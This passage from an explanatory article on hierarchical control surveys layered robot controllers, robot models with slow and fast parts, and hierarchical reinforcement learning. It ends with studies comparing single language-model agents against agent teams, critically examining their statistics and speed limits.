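| 0.1 seconds | 30 | 3 | Swings across the line, with each full cycle about 60% larger than the last |

In the last case, a cycle takes about 0.54 seconds. If no wall stopped the robot, a swing of 1 centimetre would grow to more than a metre in ten cycles, or less than six seconds.

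The fast layer is stable by itself in all three cases, and the simplified equation does not reveal any problem. It predicts that the robot with a gain of 30 will return to the line three times as fast as the one with a gain of 10. The designer of the slow layer therefore needs to know at least the longest lag the fast layer can have.

The rule of thumb that a lower loop should respond at least five times as fast as the upper one would keep εk at or below 0.2, a tenth of the limit. But it would also limit how fast the robot corrects errors. With lags of 0.1 seconds, the gain could be no higher than 2, so the robot would take about half a second to remove most of an error. If that is too slow, the engineers need a faster bottom layer.

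### One problem split among three layers

Singular perturbation theory assumes the layers already exist, whereas Matni and colleagues derive them from a single problem. In their example, a robot must visit a small circle at the centre of a square area and then go to the top right corner, without leaving the area.

An ideal controller would calculate the motor commands for the entire task at once. This is usually impractical, because the problem combines logic, such as visiting the centre before the corner, with the physics of a moving robot. Matni and colleagues describe the route in three ways: as a sequence of squares on a 14-by-14 grid, as a smooth reference path, and as the robot's actual motion. As long as all three descriptions must agree exactly, this is still the original problem. They then relax that requirement, which leaves three easier ones:

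1. The *decision layer* finds a sequence of squares that visits the two places in the right order. It treats every move to a neighbouring square as possible.
2. The *trajectory layer* finds a smooth path through those squares. It uses a simplified model that leaves out the direction the robot is facing, plans a limited distance ahead, and recalculates as the robot moves.
3. The *feedback layer* compares the robot's actual motion with the path and corrects the difference. On real robots, this layer often runs more than 1,000 times a second.

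The motors receive the sum of two commands:

u = u_planned + u_correction(e)

where e is the distance between the robot and its path. In the version with two speeds, the planned part stays fixed until the trajectory layer's next update, while the correction changes continuously. At each update, the trajectory layer starts again from the robot's measured position, so that errors in its simplified model don't build up.

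Each layer's answer is useful only if the layer below can carry it out. The decision layer relies on the trajectory layer to connect whichever squares it chooses. The trajectory layer relies on the tracking error staying within a limit, which is 0.05 in the example. It keeps the planned path within 0.95 of the centre in each direction so that the robot stays within 1.

The same margin could cause difficulty inside the grid squares, which are only about 0.14 wide. Leaving 0.05 on each side reduces the usable width to about 0.04. If the tracking error rose to 0.08, no usable width would remain, and the decision layer's plan could not be guaranteed to work even though its logic was correct. The feedback layer also depends on the trajectory layer, because it can keep the error small only if the path avoids turns too sharp for the robot. Engineers can write such requirements as formal contracts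 between layers.

Matni and colleagues admit that their method still involves some "art". It doesn't determine how many layers a system should have or what information they should exchange, and this derivation leaves out random disturbances and errors in the model. They also describe layering as the best, and arguably the only, practical way to control robots. They base that claim on engineers' experience and acknowledge that there has been very little analysis of why layering works.

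### Robot models with slow and fast parts

Since 2025, several companies have applied the same division to neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. A model large enough to recognise unfamiliar objects and interpret instructions is usually too slow to control a hand directly, so it guides a smaller, faster network. These are the companies' own figures:

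| Model | Slow part | Faster parts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix (February 2025) | 7 to 9 updates a second | 200 a second |
| Figure's Helix 02 (January 2026) | Interprets scenes and instructions | 200 a second for movement, 1,000 a second for balance |
| NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (March 2025) | 10 updates a second | 120 actions a second |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | Responds from a data centre in under 0.16 seconds | 50 actions a second |

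The slow part of Helix has about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the fast part has 80 million. The slow part sends the fast one a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the instruction. The fast part acts about 25 times on each message. Engineers can't read these messages as they could a pair of coordinates, so it is harder to tell which layer caused a mistake.

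The original Helix controlled only a humanoid robot's upper body. Helix 02 added a faster layer for balance and whole-body movement, and Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. This is a company demonstration, and one successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails.

NVIDIA reported that GR00T N1 succeeded 76.8% of the time on average in tasks with a real humanoid robot, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an established method. But GR00T N1 had also learned from much more data beforehand, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the two speeds contributed. Google DeepMind reported an average success rate of 79% on six long, dexterous tasks, after extra training for each one. Both companies have since released newer models.

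A robot that receives many actions per second can still be slow to react. Gemini Robotics takes about a quarter of a second to turn a new image into movement, but it produces actions in batches, so the robot still receives 50 a second. If a cup starts to fall, the robot may continue with a batch based on an image from before the fall.

Some newer designs drop the separate slow part. DreamZero, which NVIDIA researchers described in February 2026, uses a single model with 14 billion parameters to predict both video frames and the robot's actions. The researchers made it fast enough to run about seven times a second. It produces actions in batches, and other software still has to convert them into motor movements, so the robot still works at several speeds. Helix 02, by contrast, added a layer. It is too early to tell which approach will work better, but faster computers could make a single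 large model practical for more tasks, as Gat's argument about planning speed suggests.

### How layers fail one another

If a slow layer sends eight messages a second, the latest one can be 0.125 seconds old, plus the time taken to calculate it. A cup on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 centimetres in 0.125 seconds, enough for a hand to miss it. Figure trained Helix with a matching delay, so the fast layer learned to work with slightly old guidance. The fast layer also receives its own camera images, which let it correct for some of the movement.

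A stale command is more dangerous if the slow layer has crashed, because no new command will replace it. Brooks's later robots limited this danger by making suppression last only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending its message to stay in control. Such a short limit suits wires inside one robot better than a wireless link to a data centre, where brief interruptions would keep stopping the robot.

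The textbook robot in *Hierarchical Control* has a step limit, which stops it from trying forever to reach a locked room. But its top layer removes a destination from the list whether the robot has arrived or run out of time, so a parcel for the locked room would stay on the robot, which would never try again to deliver it. The top layer receives a report that the robot hasn't arrived, but its simple program doesn't use it.

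A useful report also has to identify the kind of failure. The robot should call someone if the door is locked, but wait if a crowd is passing. The top layer can't choose between these responses if the report is only "not arrived".

Hiding small events from the top layer saves time, but the delays they cause can add up. The hospital robot's plan to wait nine minutes and then take a six-minute detour uses all 15 minutes before the deadline. Suppose visiting hours have begun, and the bottom layer stops the robot 20 times for people in the other wing, for five seconds each time. Every stop is correct and too brief to report, but together they make the medicine 100 seconds late.

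Reporting every stop would bring back the overload that layers are meant to prevent. The middle layer could instead report the robot's average speed over the last few minutes. The top layer could then estimate realistically how long the detour takes during visiting hours and send the robot earlier.

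## Hierarchies that are learned

Engineers designed the layers of the hospital robot and chose the commands and reports that pass between them. In Figure's robots, training shaped the contents of the messages, but the company still fixed the number of layers and their speeds. A system can also learn which subtasks to use or which goals to set, but then each layer has to learn while the others are still changing.

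Most work on learned hierarchies uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Moonshot used for its orchestrator. A program trained this way usually estimates the *value* of each situation, which is the total future reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less.

### Options

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every decision covers a single step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the method to longer courses of action, called *options*. An option has a start condition that lists the situations where it is available, a policy that picks an action in each situation, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending at each point.

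One example is an option for opening a door. It is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, which always ends after one step. A program can therefore use the same method to choose between a longer option such as "open the door" and a single action such as "turn left".

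Suppose the program starts option o in situation s, and the option runs for k steps and ends in situation s′. The program then compares its old estimate, Q(s, o), with a new target:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′)

new Q(s, o) = old Q(s, o) + α · (target − old Q(s, o))

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The last term of the target is the value of the best option available in s′.

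For example, a robot takes an option that leads to a lift in three steps, and each step gives a reward of −1. The best option at the lift has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The steps contribute −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the lift contributes 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so the target is 4.58. If the old estimate was 2 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 3.29.

Decisions that each cover several steps can speed up learning. In the simplest methods, information about a reward moves back by one decision on each trip. If a robot repeats a route of 100 single steps, the reward at the end takes 100 trips to affect the estimate at the start. With options of ten steps each, it takes ten trips.

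### Feudal learning

An upper layer can also set goals for a lower one. In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), a *manager* sets tasks for a *worker*, which may set tasks for a worker of its own. Both are learned policies, unlike the language-model agents in earlier sections.

The worker earns a reward for carrying out its order, whether or not this helps with the overall task. If the order is to go east and the worker goes west and finds the goal, it gets no reward. If it goes east and the goal isn't there, it still gets its reward, and any penalty for the bad order falls on the manager. This rule lets workers learn to follow orders well before the system has ever reached the goal.

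Dayan and Hinton also limit the information each layer receives. The manager receives only whether an order succeeded and what penalties were incurred, not how the worker carried it out, and the worker isn't given the manager's reason for the order.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, divided repeatedly into quarters, down to single squares. The manager of a region could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. The system learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because it wasted time on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong places, but later it learned much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, it again started slowly and then pulled ahead, since the lower layers could already navigate the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system and advise caution about the comparison.

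One drawback of this design is that a worker has to learn to follow every order its manager might give, including useless ones, so the effort makes most sense when the tasks will change. The design can also make a problem impossible to solve if the manager's best choice depends on details it never receives.

### Good parts and a poor whole

Even after training, the maze system made some poor moves. The way the maze was divided led it to go north from one square when south would have been better. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, explains how this can happen even when every part does its own job perfectly.

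In a version of his example, a robot has to get from one room to a goal in the next. The rooms have two doors between them, and the hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal":

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If each step carries a penalty of 1, the best way to leave the room is through the near door. In the second subtask, the robot then takes the shortest path from there. It finds the best solution to each subtask, but takes 15 steps when it could have taken nine.

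Dietterich calls the 15-step policy *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask does as well as it can given the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy, here the nine-step route, earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. It may still earn less than the best policy overall. If the designer had defined the first subtask as "leave by the near door", for example, the hierarchy would have ruled out the nine-step route.

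The designer can correct the result by giving the first subtask an extra penalty that depends on the door. With a penalty of 12 at the near door and 4 at the far one, the subtask's totals become 15 and 9, so the far door becomes the better choice. But these penalties are the remaining distances to the goal, which the designer may not know. A program can guess them, solve the whole task, correct the guesses and repeat. This eventually gives a hierarchically optimal policy, though Dietterich notes that this may take as long as solving the task without a hierarchy.

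He settled for recursive optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. A robot that has learned to leave a room by the nearest door can use that skill on any errand, while the penalties above are right for only one goal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer tells a particular subtask the destination. The subtask can then choose a door to suit each errand, but it has more to learn.

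Careless subtask definitions can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, rather than just causing a detour. Suppose "go to the goal" also counts as successful when the robot leaves the second room, and a door is closer than the goal. The robot enters the second room and walks back out, because that is the quickest way to complete the subtask. It then has to leave the first room again, and can repeat this forever. Counting the subtask as successful only when the robot reaches the goal fixes the problem, but Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and hard to avoid in complex tasks.

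### Options that shrink or take over

A program can learn its options, including when each one should stop, instead of relying on a designer to specify them. If it learns only from the reward for the whole task, the options often become useless. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this problem *option degeneration*.

Options can shrink to single steps. At any moment, the program can continue the current option or stop and choose again. The current option is usually among the choices, so

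max Q(s, o′) ≥ Q(s, o)

and stopping never looks worse than continuing. Sutton and colleagues put the same fact to good use by interrupting an option whenever a better one became available, which improved on the original plan. But a program that learns its stopping rules this way has no reason to commit to anything. It may end up choosing again at every step, so the options save no decisions.

One remedy is a small penalty for stopping the current option. With a penalty of 0.5, the program continues when another option is better by 0.2 and switches when it is better by 0.8. If the penalty is too high, the program may never switch.

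A single option can also take over the task through an early lead. If one option improves slightly faster than the others, the program chooses it more often, so it gets more practice and improves further. Eventually that option does everything, and the others never learn anything useful. Designers can guard against this by making every option stop after a fixed number of steps, although the program may still choose the same one each time. Giving each option a different goal, as feudal learning does with its orders, is a stronger safeguard because the options then learn to do different things.

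### When the manager's experience goes out of date

A manager also has to learn while its worker keeps changing. Suppose that early in training the manager orders the worker to move a robot two metres east, and the poorly trained worker moves it one metre north. The system stores the order and its result so that the manager can learn from them again later. By then the worker has improved and would move the robot east as ordered, so the record would teach the manager the wrong result for that order.

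Dayan and Hinton avoided this problem by letting managers learn only from orders that the layers below had carried out. This wastes much of the experience from early in training, when most orders fail.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method that keeps the failures in the records but changes the orders. It looks for an order that would make the current worker act as the old one did, which in this case might be "one metre north". The corrected record describes what would happen if the manager gave that order now, so the manager can learn from it. HIRO's developers found a significant benefit from this correction.

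They also tried training the worker alone for two million steps and then freezing it, much as Moonshot later did with Kimi's workers while training its orchestrator. Freezing the worker keeps old records accurate, but a worker that kept learning was better at meeting the manager's goals because it could practise in each new area the robot reached.

A simpler correction is to pretend that the manager had ordered whatever the worker achieved. In *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), both this and HIRO's correction sped up learning in a simulated maze, but HIRO's worked better. The comparison used only one maze, with at least five runs of each method.

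### Does the hierarchy produce the gain?

These remedies make hierarchies easier to train but don't explain why a hierarchy should help. When a program has complete information about its situation, a policy that decides at every step can be as good as any hierarchy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigates where the advantage comes from.

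In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical methods, including HIRO, did well, while ordinary "flat" methods made almost no progress. The researchers considered whether a hierarchy learns more easily because its decisions cover more time or because its actions are more meaningful, such as "go to that corner" instead of "turn this joint". They also considered whether either feature helps it explore.

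One experiment separated learning from exploration by training a flat program alongside a hierarchical one. The flat program took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical program's experience and the rest from its own. It did about as well as the hierarchical program on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. This suggests that hierarchy's main benefit was not easier learning, since the flat program should then have failed even with the shared data. The flat program did best when its estimates used the rewards from three steps at a time, which gave it much of the benefit of longer decisions without any options.

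The researchers then replaced the hierarchical program with two flat ones, one that learned to complete the task and one that learned to reach randomly chosen places. Every few steps, the system picked the first with a probability of 80% and otherwise picked the second. A second design switched at random between five flat programs that were all learning the task. Each design matched the hierarchical method on three of the four tasks.

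Switching less often usually helped because it lets a robot see much more of its surroundings. A robot that takes 100 steps and chooses left or right at random each time typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each choice for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration. Their flat designs still borrowed a good deal from hierarchies, including several policies and a commitment to each choice for several steps, but had no upper layer that learns which goal to set. The study covers only two-layer designs with fixed decision intervals. It didn't test whether skills carry over to new tasks, where Dayan and Hinton expected the most benefit.

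### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network for solving puzzles. It has a slow module and a fast one, inspired by the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. The network learns mainly from puzzles with known answers instead of from rewards.

Each module keeps a list of numbers called its state. If x is the puzzle, the fast module updates its state z_L at every step, and the slow module updates z_H once every T steps:

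z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The fast module is meant to settle on a result for the current z_H. The slow module then uses that result to change z_H, which gives the fast module a new problem. After several of these cycles, the network reads an answer from z_H. An outer loop can repeat the whole process from the latest states, up to 16 times, to improve the answer.

Wang and colleagues reported that the model, which has 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. Newer language models solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the result is interesting mainly because the model is tiny compared with a language model.

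With 1,000 training examples, the paper's model scored 55.0% on hard Sudoku puzzles and 74.5% on mazes, although the abstract also claims nearly perfect performance on both with that many. The nearly perfect Sudoku result came from a training set of about 3.8 million puzzles.

Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's state varied in, as evidence that the modules had taken on different roles. Before training, the figure was close to 41 for both modules. After training, it was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. They compare this with a similar pattern in the brains of mice, but say the evidence is only correlational. It doesn't show that the division of roles improved the scores.

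ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that aren't public. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model and considered the drop from the public puzzles too small to suggest overfitting. It then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

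| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one standard network of the same size | Falls by about 5 percentage points at most |
| Run the outer loop twice instead of once | Rises by 13 points |
| Run the outer loop eight times instead of once | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 puzzles in the test, using their example pairs | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The two modules therefore contributed little, and even the 5 points may come partly from the extra computation they use. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, particularly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

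ARC Prize also found that when the model answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a code for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's example pairs. It has to learn what the code means from the examples during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well with larger datasets, but that codes worked much better with so few puzzles.

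### One network instead of two

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) rebuilt the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a single small network for both jobs. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

Her tests on Sudoku, using 1,000 training puzzles, show which changes mattered most:

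| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks | 82.4% |
| With one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| With seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| With the older model's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The training shortcut made by far the largest difference. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model saves memory by adjusting its modules using only the last update of each state. This is justified if the states have settled by then. But the fast module gets only two updates for each update of the slow one, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the states were still changing at that point. Her model learns from a full cycle of updates instead.

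She also interprets the two states more simply, with one holding the current answer and the other holding working notes, so she sees no need to call them levels of a hierarchy. Her model still runs at two speeds, with six updates to the notes for each update to the answer. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) still calls the states "high-level" and "low-level". Under the definition used here, neither model is clearly hierarchical, because there is no direct evidence that the slow state sets goals for the fast one.

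Other researchers have largely accepted that repetition matters more than hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) says that later analyses found this, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper won first place in the 2025 paper awards.

Repetition adds computation, though. The network has only two layers, but repeated passes through them can add up to 672 layers for one answer, and on ARC-AGI the system repeats this for 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle before choosing the most common answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, point out that the original results leave it unclear how much of the score comes from the design and how much from this kind of extra computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that sharing one network between both jobs saves parameters but hardly reduces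 the computation needed for an answer.

The advantage of a single network may not extend to robots. When Nachum and colleagues merged the networks for HIRO's two layers, the simulated robot did worse. The layers had very different jobs, with one choosing places to go and the other moving the joints. The puzzle network's two jobs are more alike, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much when they have so few puzzles to learn from. She has no theory to support this, and two networks might do better with more training data.

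## Does dividing the work beat a single agent on the same budget?

In the puzzle models, extra computation mattered far more than the division into two modules. Teams of language-model agents, such as Anthropic's research system, usually use many more tokens than a single agent, so the same may be true of them. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same budget as the team.

Kim and colleagues attempted this on a large scale. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

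- Independent: three agents work on the task separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- Distributed: three agents debate for three rounds and look for a consensus. The paper calls this design "decentralized".
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

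The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models have appeared since. Four of the six tests used all nine models, and the other two used eight because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each configuration was one model in one design on one test, so the five designs gave 4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 260 configurations.

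### Gains and losses by task

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each test and how much each kind of team changed it:

| Test | Single agent | Centralised | Distributed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Research across web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
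| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The hybrid design gained 73.1% on financial analysis and lost 39.1% on crafting, the smallest loss of any team on that test.

Averaged over all the tests and team designs, the change was −0.3%, because the gains on the finance test almost cancelled the losses elsewhere. Without that test, the average would be about −15%.

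The agents' records suggest why finance and crafting had such different results. One crafting task was to make a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

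On the finance test, a single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and then spent turns three to seven following one lead after another, without researching the question broadly enough. In a centralised team, one agent covered regulation and news, another read the filings and a third studied the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. These parts of the question hardly depend on one another, whereas each crafting step depends on the one before it.

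A good orchestrator would have given the whole crafting job to one worker. The loss on that test therefore comes partly from always using a team, even when the task doesn't need one.

### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues say that every design had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Their settings and other measurements cast doubt on whether this describes the total computation each design used. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 in total (three each in each of five rounds) and the agents in a distributed team could take 27.

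| | Single | Independent | Distributed | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns taken | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Success per token, compared with a single agent | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often, but the teams' success per token was less than a third of the single agents', which implies that the teams used roughly three times as many tokens. The matched budget may cover only reasoning and leave out messages between agents.

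This strengthens the case for a single agent on most of the tests, since the teams used more tokens overall and usually gained little or nothing. But it makes the finance result less convincing, because the single agent there couldn't cover enough ground, and one with 45 steps might have closed part of the gap.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when the single agent is already good. In their results, adding agents tends to lower performance once the single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%.

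The number comes from a regression, which is a formula fitted to all 260 results. In the relevant part of the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

The threshold is less precise than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

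The second coefficient is uncertain too. Results on the same test tend to resemble one another, so 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the coefficient's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, but a different coefficient has the strongest result on this check. That coefficient shows only that every design tends to do better where the single agent does better.

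In a separate check on the software and command-line tests, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). That figure matches the results if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. The best of four scores can easily be high by luck, especially as each score comes from only 20 tasks and typically has a confidence interval of about 20 percentage points either way. The averages for these two tests also seem to include Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't on the paper's list of models.

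The threshold is less useful for choosing a design in advance. On the command-line test, six of the eight listed models scored below 45% alone. Of those six, two did better with an orchestrator, two did the same and two did worse.

Some individual results fit the idea well. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the software bugs when working alone and 35% in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone but only 50% with an orchestrator.

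### Do errors multiply 17 times?

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for distributed teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attribute the lower figures to agents checking each other's work before using it.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and a single agent failed on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures, because independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent and had no coordination failures.

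Error amplification also predicts success poorly. Distributed teams scored higher on it than centralised ones but succeeded slightly more often. In the regression, which included the other measures, it had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It had a significant effect only in combination with the single agent's success rate, with amplification doing more harm when that rate was high. This gives the 45% threshold some indirect support.

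The researchers also used a single value of each measure for each design across all six tests. With only five designs, a regression has little basis for separating the effect of error amplification from the effects of their other differences.

The coordination measures add little to the formula's predictions. A formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Adding sixteen more terms, including all the coordination measures, raised this to 37.3%. The standard deviation between rounds of this check was 17 percentage points, so the 1.3-point gain could easily be chance. The full formula also has the highest, and therefore worst, AIC (a score that penalises extra terms) of the four versions tested, although the paper calls it the best.

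Kim and colleagues report that the full formula identifies the best design for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, which came from the same six tests. They then tried the formula on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The formula predicted that the hybrid design would score highest with all three models, but it didn't with any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid design scored 39% and the single agent scored 45%.

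Later papers often quote an earlier version of the study, which covered 180 configurations on four tests. Some of its conclusions weakened when the study expanded to six tests. Extra turns had seemed to do more harm when a task involved many tools (p < 0.001), but the estimated effect is now about a fifth as large and no longer significant (p = 0.211).

### The limit on speed

A team may be worth having even if it succeeds no more often than a single agent, because it may finish sooner. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible gain. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, then n agents can speed it up by at most

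S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours can be shared among several agents. Five agents need 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, so they are about 3.6 times as fast. Even a thousand agents would need more than an hour, because the remaining hour can't be divided.

| Share that can run in parallel | Two agents | Five agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
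| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | Less than 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | Less than 2 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | Less than 1.25 |

The law assumes that coordination takes no time, so real teams should do worse.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared these limits with the speed of teams of up to five agents. Each team used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and had to write 20 short functions for a maths library, a data analysis or a drawing program. In the most parallel version of each task, 18 functions were independent. In the most sequential version, 16 formed a chain, each relying on the one before.

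In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started. It gave each chain to one agent and shared out the other functions in turn. Teams gained most on the parallel tasks and almost nothing on the sequential ones, as the law predicts. Even on the parallel tasks, teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent each other messages:

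| Median result | Assigned beforehand | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's delay in each round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than one agent. Much of the trouble came from overlapping work. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

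Agents also overwrote each other's files and started functions before the functions they depended on were ready. Others kept sending messages when they had nothing to do. For 13 rounds in a row, one Claude agent sent the same report that it was blocked.

Self-organised teams did have shorter delays than teams with fixed assignments, because a fast agent could take on work that a slow one hadn't started.

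The true gap in speed may be wider than the table shows. The researchers reran attempts that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that still didn't finish. Only self-organised teams needed reruns, 91 in total, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. The comparison also measures the time until the agents reported that they had finished, without checking that the final code passed its tests, so a team could have finished quickly with faulty code.

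Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned functions "centralized", but those teams had no active controller. A program assigned the work using a complete list of functions and their dependencies, and did nothing after the agents started. An orchestrator usually has to work out the parts for itself, which uses tokens and can go wrong. Unlike the program, it can also step in during the work, for example by moving a task from a slow agent to an idle one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for dividing the work clearly in advance, but it doesn't show how well an orchestrator would do.

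On the sequential tasks, teams with assigned functions used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In the self-organised teams, token use rose with each added agent, but speed did not.

### Settings between the extremes

If central control and self-organisation both have drawbacks, a mixture might do better than either. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system with an adjustable parameter, d, that ranges from 0 to 1. When d is 0, the whole task goes to a centralised system that plans, selects workers and reviews their results, and when d is 1, it goes to AgentNet, the network of agents that execute, split or forward tasks.

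In between, a coordinator divides the task into pieces and sends each piece to one system or the other at random. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and each goes to AgentNet with probability 2d. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2d − 1. AgentNet therefore gets about 40% of the pieces at both d = 0.2 and d = 0.7, but the pieces are larger at d = 0.7.

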